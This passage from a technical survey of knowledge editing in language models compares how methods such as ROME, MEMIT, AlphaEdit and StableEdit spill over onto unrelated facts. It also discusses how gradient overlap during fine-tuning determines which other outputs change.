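
Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP layer with a network that imitates the layer's output using 4,096 features, most of which are easier to interpret than the original units. They calculated the strength of every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in all.

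These connections can't vary independently. Just the direct ones, from input tokens and positions to output tokens, number about 21 million, and each is the dot product of two lists of 256 numbers. Changing any one of those numbers changes thousands of connections.

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows it in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

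It seldom has much effect, though. Turner and colleagues measure a connection's *effectiveness* by roughly how much the next-token distribution would change without it. For a connection of strength $w$ to output token $j$, this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2 \times \text{average of } s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $s$ is the activity of the connection's source and $p_j$ the probability of the token. Take a source with activity 1. A connection of strength 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. One of strength 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026, nearly 6,000 times as much. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model make "utions" so unlikely. This is the protection by margins described earlier, now measured in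 a trained model.

Most connections matter very little. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70%, the loss on new text rose by only 0.01, so the typical probability of the right token fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. When only 1% were left, the model predicted text much worse.

They also estimated, for a random sample of 7,765 connections, whether removing each one would raise or lower the loss. About 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect and the rest were harmful. When the individual effects were added up, the helpful connections reduced the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones increased it. Nearly all the connections with the largest effects were helpful, presumably because training tends to correct harmful connections unless they hardly affect the output.

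So unrelated things in this model have many connections, most of which are harmless on ordinary text. It is harder to say what this means for changing the weights of a large model, because Turner and colleagues point out that removing one connection doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights. For example, raising one number in a token's input row changes the token's direct connections to all 4,096 output tokens at once.

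The 70% were also harmless only while the rest of the model stayed the same. The model is unlikely to write "utions" after "IN" because other connections make other endings more likely, and an edit that weakened those connections could cause the model to write it.

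## What happens to other knowledge when facts are edited?

The overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured are so small that one edit should leave nearly every other subject alone. The usual check is Meng and colleagues' neighbourhood test, which uses CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. Each statement supplies an edit, such as changing the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The test then prompts the edited model about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is true, with text such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". For an edit that changes where avocados grow from trees to underground, the neighbours would be other things that grow on trees, such as mangoes.

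Single edits look very local by this measure. A ROME edit lowers GPT-J's score by only a few points. MEMIT, a successor that spreads each change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once, lowers it even less, from 83% to 82%.

The test's design makes good scores easier to get. The prompts never mention the edited subject, so the matrix never receives the one key at which the edit applies in full. The score also compares only two words, so a model whose answer for Montesquieu changed from "French" to "Russian" would still pass as long as "French" remained more likely than "English".

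### Mentioning the edited subject

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) introduced CounterFact+, a version of the test that puts a statement of the edited fact before each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the share of prompts each model passed.

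| | Prompt alone | Edit sentence in front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned in one layer | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned in one layer | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |

The extra sentence lowers even the unedited model's score, because it puts the word "English" right before the question. The effect of the edit is therefore measured by the gap between the edited and unedited models' scores. For ROME on GPT-J, that gap is 4 percentage points on the original prompts and 30 with the extra sentence in front. Fine-tuning does less damage on this test, but it also teaches the new fact less well, as its low score on paraphrases showed earlier.

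Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the editing method ROME to make GPT-2 Medium place the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Words connected with Rome, such as "Vatican", also got higher scores. They call such edits "loud facts".

The algebra of a rank-one edit suggests why this happens. Obama's key may hardly overlap with the Louvre's, but the text also mentions the Louvre, and at that word the spillover coefficient is exactly 1, so the edited matrix adds the whole new value to the residual stream. Later attention layers can carry that value to any later position, including the end of "Obama was born in". ROME finds the value by searching for a vector that makes "Rome" the likely next word in sentences about the Louvre's location. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Louvre is a",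 which helps to preserve what kind of thing the model takes the Louvre to be, but it doesn't test text that mentions the Louvre and then turns to another subject.

So orthogonal keys protect a topic only in text that doesn't mention the edited concept. After the avocado edit, the model should answer a question about inheritance tax as it did before, but its answer might change if the question mentions a farmer who left an avocado orchard to a daughter.

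### What the locality scores miss

CounterFact+ still checks whether the model ranks a particular answer above a particular alternative. Liu and colleagues argue that any test with a fixed right answer is a poor measure of locality, because the model may not have given that answer even before the edit. They put 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, another common set of editing tests, to an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct. A second language model judged that only about 33% of the replies agreed with the listed answers.

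When the model agreed with the listed answer, it produced the exact string for only 0.5% of questions, since "MIT" doesn't count as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Researchers often use a more lenient score, which gives the model the correct answer up to each token and checks whether it predicts the next one. On that score, the model got 40.6% of tokens right where it agreed with the answer and 37.6% where it disagreed. The score mostly reflects how answers are worded, because any model that has seen "Massachusetts Institute of" can guess "Technology".

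Besides the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they propose a simpler way to compare the model with its former self. It takes the $k$ most likely next tokens before editing, $S_k$, and after editing, $S'_k$, and computes the share that stayed:

$$\frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, this is simply the share of prompts on which the most likely token is still the same.

To see which measures respond to real differences, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch with MEMIT. They varied $\lambda$, the weight MEMIT places on leaving other keys alone, by a factor of 10,000. As they weakened this protection, the usual neighbourhood score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share of prompts with an unchanged top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

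They then compared ten editing methods, again with 2,000 edits in one batch. At its normal setting, MEMIT had a neighbourhood score of 87.7%, close to the unedited model's 89.3%. But it had changed the top token on 23% of the CounterFact prompts and on 54% of the ZsRE questions.

Some of the ZsRE change may be a change of style rather than a loss of knowledge. After the edits, the model's rate of exact matches rose from 0.2% to 5.1%, which would happen if two thousand short answers had taught it to skip introductory phrases. That would still be spillover, since the edits weren't meant to change the model's style.

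A method can also score well on locality by changing little. WISE, for example, left the top token unchanged on 97.7% of the CounterFact prompts, but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

### Prompts that share words with the edit

Rizwan and colleagues used a distribution-based test to study the problem of shared wording. They edited facts from CounterFact with a method called AlphaEdit and used two kinds of prompts about other subjects. One kind kept the wording of the edit but changed the name, for example from "Avocados grow" to "Apricots grow". The other kind asked for the same information about the other subject in very different words.

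The most likely next token changed on 56.6% of the prompts with shared wording and on 49.3% of the others. Some word that an edit had introduced as a new answer appeared among the 50 most likely tokens on 8.5% of the first kind and 4.3% of the second. Shared wording therefore accounts for only a small part of the spillover, since the answer also changed on about half of the prompts that shared little wording with the edit. (The overall level depends on how many edits a model has taken, so these rates don't describe a single edit.)

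### Facts that should have changed

An edit can also change too little. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of tests called RippleEdits for the facts around an edit. If the edit says that avocados grow underground, their six criteria would look something like this:

- **Logical generalisation:** a list of things that grow underground includes avocados.
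- **Facts about the new answer:** it is dark underground, so avocados grow in the dark.
- **Facts about other subjects:** the main ingredient of guacamole grows underground.
- **Other names:** alligator pears, which are avocados, grow underground.
- **Preservation:** if an edit adds Norway to the countries that grow avocados, Mexico stays on the list.
- **Other properties:** avocado flesh is still green.

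They counted only successful edits and test questions that the model could answer before the edit. ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. Scores on other names were at least 87% in every setting. The harder criteria had much lower scores, such as 27% on logical generalisation and 38% on facts about other subjects for ROME on GPT-2 XL.

The score was also only 38% on other properties of the same subject. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, which was unrelated to them, but it got most of them wrong afterwards. The same method on the same model still passes 76% of the neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects. So an edit about avocados is likely to spill over most onto other facts about avocados. The formula predicts this because a question about the colour of avocados has much the same key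 at "avocados" as a question about where they grow. The matrix returns the new value for both, and only later layers can distinguish the questions.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA 7B by hand. In 20.5% of them, the model still gave the old answer. In 45% it avoided the question with text like "unknown", and in the remaining 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. So the edit usually affected the neighbouring fact but didn't produce the right new answer. Overlap passes on a fraction of the push towards "underground", but this doesn't make the model infer what follows from avocados growing there.

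A model can often work out what follows from a new fact when the fact is in its prompt. For comparison with editing, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA 7B, this scored 29 points higher on average than the editing method ROME. The model can use a fact in the prompt in all its later computation, while an edit only makes it tend to produce a certain answer after a certain key.

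### Locality against consistency

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of failure by running the RippleEdits tests on GPT-J with five editing methods. The first column of figures gives the share of dependent facts that changed as they should, and the second gives the share of facts the model should have kept but lost.

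| Method | Dependent facts updated | Other facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60% | 66% |
| MEMIT | 58% | 66% |
| PMET | 59% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 71% |
| GLAME | 68% | 54% |

AlphaEdit updated more dependent facts than ROME but also lost more of the facts that didn't depend on the edit. This tradeoff is hard to avoid with a simple rank-one edit. Suppose we edit a fact about avocado, and the keys for guacamole and mango both have a spillover coefficient of 0.6 with avocado. Guacamole should get the whole change and mango none of it, but both get 60%. A stronger edit would bring guacamole closer to the full change but also alter mango more, and a weaker edit would do the reverse.

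GLAME did better on both counts. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to account for related facts. An editing method can therefore ease the conflict, but it needs a source other than the overlaps for information about what follows from the edit.

Huang and colleagues grouped edits by how close the keys of neighbouring facts were to the edited key. The closer the keys of the facts to be preserved, the more of those facts the model lost. Dependent facts were updated successfully more often when their keys were moderately close, but less often when the keys were very close and the facts needed different answers. These are correlations, and other work has linked the spread of edits to gradient overlap instead.

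The drop at very close range has a simple explanation. If an edited matrix $W'$ must return the value $v_i$ for one key and $v_j$ for another, then

$$\|v_i - v_j\| \;\le\; \|W'\|\;\|k_i-k_j\|$$

where $\|W'\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. If the two keys are 0.1 apart and their values must be 1 apart, the matrix has to lengthen some direction at least tenfold. Any other key with a part along that direction then gets a large change too.

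Their own method, JNO, plans the values for a whole neighbourhood before it changes any weights. It starts from a list of facts that should change and a list of facts that should stay. For the facts that should change, it chooses values $v_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i -\log P(\text{new answer}_i \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i-v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes the new answers likely. The second keeps each change small, especially where $d_i$ is large, meaning the key is close to the key of a fact that should not change. The third discourages very different values for keys that are close together (large $s_{ij}$). If the planned values still don't produce the new answers, the method does not make the edit, which happened for 3.7% of requests on Llama 3 8B.

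In that model, JNO scored 72% and 64% on two measures of preserved facts, compared with 56% and 41% for AlphaEdit. On logical generalisation, JNO scored 72% and AlphaEdit 60%. Every method compared received the dependent facts as additional edits, so none had to infer what else should change. When Huang and colleagues removed the second term, the preservation scores fell by 16 and 19 points. Removing the third term mainly lowered scores on the dependent facts, by about 11 points.

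### How edits build up

Even one edit at a time would be a limited tool if its side effects added up. According to the sum that Hu and colleagues derive, $n$ ROME edits in a row to the same matrix change the output for some other key $k'$ by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(k_i,k')\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$$

where $s$ is the spillover coefficient and $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before edit $i$. That matrix already contains the earlier edits. Writing them out gives

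$$\delta_i = (v_i - W_0k_i) \;-\; \sum_{m<i} s(k_m,k_i)\,\delta_m$$

So each edit must change its own fact and also cancel the effect of earlier edits on that fact's key. As interference builds up, the next edit has to be larger, and larger edits add more interference.

The earlier estimate, in which spillover grows with the square root of the number of edits, left out this feedback. Suppose that every fact needs a change of size $D$ from the original matrix, that the squared coefficients average $c$, and that their signs are random. Then the typical disturbance of an unrelated key after $n$ edits is

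$$D\,\sqrt{(1+c)^n - 1}$$

For small $n$ this is close to the old estimate, $D\sqrt{cn}$. With $c=1/4{,}096$, the disturbance is $1.3D$ after 4,096 edits, where the old estimate gives $D$, and $12D$ after 20,480 edits, where the old estimate gives $2.2D$. If the coefficients were typically 0.1, so that $c=0.01$, it would reach $12D$ after only 500 edits. Real editing methods search for each edit's values in the model as already edited, so the disturbance won't follow this formula closely. But the formula shows how a slow decline can turn into a collapse even when the kind of edit stays the same.

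In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B one at a time and added up the changes to a matrix. They tracked the sum's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. With ROME, this value was 7 after 10 edits, 16 after 100 and 58 after 200. With MEMIT, it was 7, 23 and 935. MEMIT's fortyfold rise between the 100th and 200th edits suggests that its later edits were much larger than its early ones.

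In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured noise in the edits themselves, meaning how far the output at each edited key had moved beyond the change its own edit made. As this noise grew in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, the share of successful edits fell slowly at first, then sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Models with a lot of noise from MEMIT edits could no longer write coherent text.

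### Limiting the largest directions

Ma and colleagues connect the damage to the matrix's *condition number*, its largest singular value divided by its smallest:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

One paper proves an upper limit on how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return its original value. The limit grows with the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. In the paper's measurements, edits raised the largest singular value and barely changed the smallest. If a matrix's singular values run from 0.5 to 10 and edits raise the largest to 100, $\kappa$ goes from 20 to 200.

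Their remedy, PRUNE, takes the singular value decomposition of the summed edits and shrinks the largest singular values, without changing the original matrix. They argue that large singular values come mainly from repetition, since making the same edit $N$ times multiplies its singular value by $N$ but teaches the model nothing new. Models edited with PRUNE kept more of their ability to answer questions and summarise text than models edited by the same methods without it.

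But we can't infer much about a typical key from an upper limit on the worst case, and shrinking a direction also weakens any edit that relies on it. In Cao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 XL, the model produced the new answer for 7.9% of edits with PRUNE and 25.7% with MEMIT, by the stricter of two success measures.

### Keeping edits out of used directions

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, restricts each edit to directions that other keys don't use. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, set out the method and tested it again. It collects the keys of knowledge to be preserved as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Those whose eigenvalues are practically zero become the columns of $U_0$, which gives the projection

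$$P = U_0U_0^{\top}$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ removes its part along all directions that the preserved keys use. If the method adds $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$, the output for a preserved key $k_0$ changes by $\Delta Pk_0$, which is zero when $Pk_0$ is zero. The method then finds the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2$$

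where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. The second term protects those earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small.

ROME's whitening makes an edit avoid directions more strongly the more common they are. AlphaEdit blocks some directions completely and treats the rest as free. This is consistent with the earlier argument that no edit can avoid all spillover if the model's keys span the whole space, because the keys' components along the free directions are close to zero but not exactly zero. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit and MEMIT had similar neighbourhood scores after 2,000 edits, but AlphaEdit changed the next-token distribution more.

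The earlier two-dimensional example shows the risk. Avocado had the key $(3,1)$ and inheritance tax $(3,-1)$, and the squared coordinates averaged 9 and 1. If AlphaEdit treated the 1 as zero, the edit could use only the second axis, where the two keys are $1$ and $-1$. Inheritance tax would then get the full avocado edit in reverse, whereas ROME's version left it unchanged. Real models have thousands of directions, so the parts of two keys that lie outside the protected directions will rarely line up like this. But if the protected directions fully cover the avocado key, AlphaEdit can't change what the model associates with avocados, because $\Delta Pk$ is zero whatever $\Delta$ is.

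Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, as in the original experiments. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of the edits succeeded, which confirms the published result. But the neighbourhood score fell from 89% to 69% in Llama 3 8B and from 83% to 76% in GPT-J, so the guarantee for preserved keys did not cover all the facts people would want to preserve.

The researchers got good results with Qwen2.5-3B, but Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B ended up with fewer than half of the edits in place. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the researchers suspect that this rescaling breaks the assumption that a change to the matrix reaches the residual stream unaltered.

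The protection failed with more edits. After 5,000 edits, the share of successful edits was 48% or 49% in all four models Suresh and Hariharan tested, and the neighbourhood scores were between 47% and 51%. Both scores compare two possible answers, so random guessing would give about 50%. After 10,000 edits, the share of successful edits was back at 98% in GPT-J and 69% in Llama 3 8B, but stayed near 48% in the other two models. The researchers can't say whether GPT-J recovered or the evaluation went wrong.

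The edits also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's scores had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. After about 5,000 edits, the model became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions.

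### Separating what the edits write

AlphaEdit controls which keys an edit responds to. Cao and colleagues point out that the noise also depends on what the edits write. If edit $i$ adds $\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$ to the matrix, the squared size of all the edits' combined effect on a key $k$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} (k\cdot\beta_i)\,(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)\,(\beta_j\cdot k)$$

AlphaEdit makes the factors $k\cdot\beta_i$ smaller than MEMIT does, but it doesn't control the middle factor, the overlap between the output vectors. DeltaEdit keeps each new output vector orthogonal to those of earlier edits whenever the accumulated disturbance at the new key passes a threshold. All the terms with $i\neq j$ then drop out, so spillover grows with the square root of the number of edits, as it would if the contributions were random, even when the edits would otherwise push in the same direction.

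DeltaEdit's reported improvement in editing performance is 16.8% over the strongest alternative. But the residual stream has only as many orthogonal output directions as it has dimensions, so DeltaEdit never blocks more than three quarters of them. It also makes sense for edits that all make the model output "underground" to write similar vectors.

### Removing what all edits share

The methods that last longest take a related step, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the method computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. It then subtracts the average gradient $m$ of all edits so far and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, entry by entry:

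$$\tilde g = \frac{g-m}{\sigma}$$

It applies the same treatment to the keys, but uses the normalised keys only to set the size of each target. Finally, it looks for a change $\Delta$ that moves the output for each original key $k_i$ towards a target $t_i$ pointing along $-\tilde g_i$, while keeping the change small:

$$\min_\Delta\; \sum_i \|\Delta k_i - t_i\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

The average gradient is the component that all edits share. Without the subtraction, every edit would add this component to the weights again, and the total would grow in proportion to the number of edits. With the subtraction, successive weight changes were nearly orthogonal in the reported measurements on GPT-J. Subtracting the average has an effect on the edits' output vectors similar to that of whitening on keys.

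The average also becomes more accurate as edits accumulate. In one experiment, the second half of a sequence of edits worked better when it followed the first half than when it was applied alone. The researchers' method, StableEdit, therefore begins with warm-up edits. It also whitens the gradients fully instead of rescaling each entry separately.

Normalisation can make edits large enough to work, as well as preventing damage. When Ma and colleagues removed it from StableEdit and made 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B, the model gave 39.13% of the new answers, almost the same as the 39.14% it gave before editing. The model hadn't collapsed, but the edits were too small to have any effect.

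### How many edits a model can take

Hu and colleagues put the limit for plain ROME or MEMIT at dozens or hundreds of sequential edits. The table shows how later methods perform on versions of Llama 3 8B. The first two rows are from Suresh and Hariharan, and the others from the StableEdit experiments.

| Method and test set | Edits | New answers before editing | New answers after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
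| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 2,000 | 8% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 5,000 | 8% | 49% |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 20,000 | 37% | 86% |
| AlphaEdit, FEVER | 20,000 | 0% | 6% |
| StableEdit, ZsRE | 20,000 | 37% | 91% |
| StableEdit, FEVER | 20,000 | 0% | 98% |
| StableEdit, WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 25% | 72% |

The test sets score answers differently, so percentages can be compared only within one set. The limit depends on the facts as well as the method. AlphaEdit was at chance after 5,000 edits from CounterFact but kept working through 20,000 from ZsRE. One possible reason is that ZsRE edits need smaller changes to the model. CounterFact consists of false statements to which the model assigns very low probability, while ZsRE contains true answers, many of which the model has already partly learned.

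Half a million edits is far more than the simple accumulation formula would allow, so the edits can't be acting like independent random additions of a fixed size. Broad abilities also seem to survive for a while. Llama 3 8B's scores on five language tasks stayed roughly stable through 30,000 edits with methods that use normalisation, but fell quickly with the other methods.

It is much less clear whether other knowledge stays the same. After the 500,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 54%. A method that changed only the edited facts would have left the score unchanged. The edits may have taught the model useful facts or the expected style of answer, but either way they changed its answers to many unrelated questions.

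Liu and colleagues compared ten methods, including RLEdit, which also uses this normalisation. RLEdit left the most likely next token unchanged on only 2.6% of the CounterFact prompts. This may understate what it can do, because it is meant for long sequences of edits and Liu and colleagues made all 2,000 edits in one batch.

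## What happens to other topics when a model is trained on text about one?

ROME and its successors change a selected matrix in a selected direction. Ordinary training on text in which avocados grow underground changes every matrix in the model at once, without a selected direction. The argument from overlapping patterns still applies, but now the gradients, which have one entry for every weight in the model, need to be nearly orthogonal.

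### One training step in a whole network

Let $f(x)$ be an output of the model for the text $x$, such as the score of "underground" after "Avocados grow", and let $f(x')$ be an output for some other text. The gradient $\nabla f(x')$ lists how fast that second output changes with each weight. If the weights change by small amounts $\Delta w$, then to a first approximation

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \nabla f(x')\cdot\Delta w$$

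A gradient step on $x$ makes the change $\Delta w = -\eta\,\chi\,\nabla f(x)$, where $\chi$ is how fast the loss rises with $f(x)$. Putting this in gives

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\chi\;\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

The dot product of the two outputs' gradients is their *gradient overlap*, which theorists call the neural tangent kernel. If the two gradients have equal length, the second output changes by the change in the first times the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

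The rule for a single matrix is contained in this one. Suppose a matrix receives the key $k$ on the avocado text, and let $g$ record how fast $f(x)$ changes with each entry of the matrix's output. The part of the gradient that belongs to this matrix is $g\,k^{\top}$. Its overlap with the corresponding part for the other text is

$$(g\cdot g')\,(k\cdot k')$$

The full gradient overlap is the sum of these products over all matrices and all pairs of token positions, one from each text. The factor $k\cdot k'$ also appears in rank-one edits. The factor $g\cdot g'$ measures whether the same change in the matrix's output would raise both scores.

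This gives unrelated topics some extra protection. In the earlier calculation, two unrelated keys had a cosine of 0.32 after the ReLU. If $g$ and $g'$ have a cosine of 0.05, the two gradients in that matrix have a cosine of only 0.016. But $g$ and $g'$ are more likely to be similar when both outputs are scores of the same word. So the score of "underground" after "Mangoes grow" is at risk both because the keys are similar and because $g$ and $g'$ are likely to be.

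A language model has a score for every token, and these scores compete. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the version for a whole next-token distribution $\pi$, which Ren and Sutherland derived in 2024:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\;A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x)$$

$G$ lists the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's score, which is the same $p_j - y_j$ as in the gradient for the output matrix. $K$ is a table of overlaps between the gradients of the scores in one text and the gradients of the scores in the other. $A$ subtracts the probability-weighted average change from each score's change, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

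Suppose the model gives "on" a probability of 0.6 and "underground" a probability of 0.001 after both "Avocados grow" and "Mangoes grow". Let $\eta K$ be 0.5 between a token's score after "Avocados grow" and the same token's score after "Mangoes grow", and zero between the scores of different tokens. One training step on "Avocados grow underground" then raises the score of "underground" after "Mangoes grow" by 0.5 and lowers the score of "on" by 0.3. The probability of "underground" nearly doubles to about 0.002, and the probability of "on" falls to about 0.53.

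These formulas describe a single small training step. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) explains when they also describe a whole training run. Each step must be small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and the gradients must stay roughly as they were before training. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved this way if the prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. The models in these experiments were trained to fill in masked words, so we can't be sure the same holds for a current chat model.

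### Which facts move together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used gradients to predict which related facts an edit would change. For a question $q_x$ with answer $a_x$ and a related question $q_y$ with answer $a_y$, their measure is

$$\text{GradSim} = \cos\big(\nabla_w P(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_w P(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

"Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?" introduces GradSim, the cosine similarity between a model's gradients on two related facts, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship and the language he speaks. The paper reports edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, followed by tests on RippleEdits questions about other facts that ought to have changed. The models answered better when GradSim was higher, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

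The points behind that correlation formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either.

GradSim also explains some odd failures. After an edit that made DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit made "Syria" more likely after both. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models often gave "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and "Syria" had the higher GradSim with the edited fact. In Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, GradSim between the two languages was mostly near zero, and edits made in one language seldom changed answers in the other.

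The most important result for locality is that GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's probability on RippleEdits questions whose answers should stay the same. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is specific to facts that should change. I doubt this, because the derivation doesn't distinguish between changes people want and changes they don't. The measure more likely misses something about these questions. ROME and MEMIT don't take plain gradient steps, and GradSim compares the gradients of the old answers, while the edit makes a new answer more likely.

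Evidence from ordinary training fits the rule better. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) studied questions whose gradients pointed against those of the new training data, so that learning the new data should make the old answers worse. Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the MMLU exam questions in the third with the strongest opposition, but only 1.4% in the third with the weakest. For medical exam questions, the figures were 62.8% and 20.6%. That 20.6% is high for the group that should be safest under the rule, so small overlaps on single questions don't rule out forgetting over a whole training run.

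### Adam gives small gradients a bigger say

Most language models train with Adam, not with plain gradient steps. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam comes close to using only the sign of each gradient entry. The rule then becomes

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\chi)\;\nabla f(x')\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x)\big)$$

An example with two weights shows how this can affect locality. Suppose the avocado output has the gradient (1, 0.01) and the tax output has the gradient (0, 1). A plain gradient step that raises the avocado output by 1 raises the tax output by 0.01. A step that uses only the signs of the gradient moves both weights equally, so the same rise in the avocado output raises the tax output by 0.99. Adam moves the second weight as far as the first, even though the second has little effect on the avocado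 output.

A real model has billions of weights, and many of their small contributions to the change in an unrelated topic should cancel. But two topics with nearly orthogonal gradients can still affect each other more under Adam than the cosine between those gradients suggests. Later in training, each Adam step depends on the whole history of gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no formula of this kind describes Adam in general when the batches are large.

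### When spillover is unavoidable

The gradient rule describes how far one output moves. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a population of other outputs moves when a model learns a few new examples.

They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on texts drawn from some other population, such as questions about tax law:

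$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(f_{\text{after}}(x')-f_{\text{before}}(x'))^2\big]$$

Take $m$ training examples. All weighted sums of their gradients form the *fine-tuning tangent space*, which contains every change that gradient descent can make as long as the gradients stay fixed. The *tangent-space overlap* $\gamma$ records how strongly the other population responds to changes in this space. It is the response in the direction where that population responds least:

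$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(\nabla f(x')\cdot v)^2\big]$$

where $v$ ranges over vectors of length 1 in the tangent space. Let $r$ be the list of errors on the new examples before training, and let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of the matrix $J$ whose rows are the examples' gradients. With $c$ as a constant, the theorem says

$$\text{Spill} \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

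For a linear model, the proof has two steps. First, the change in weights $\Delta$ must satisfy $J\Delta = -r$ to remove the errors, so its length is at least $\|r\|/\sigma$. Second, $\Delta$ lies in the tangent space, so the average squared change on the other population is at least $\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2$. For non-linear models, most of the proof shows that the gradients change too little during training to invalidate this argument.

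The theorem explains why keeping the weights close to their old values doesn't prevent spillover. Suppose the avocado output has the gradient (1, 1) and the tax output (1, 0), and we want to raise the avocado output by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights by (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71, and raises the tax output by 0.5. The change (0, 1) is longer, with a distance of 1, but it also raises the avocado output by 1 and leaves the tax output unchanged. In a linear model, gradient descent already finds the shortest change that fits the new examples, so a penalty on distance reduces spillover only by leaving the examples partly unlearned. ROME's whitened edit instead uses a longer change to reduce spillover.

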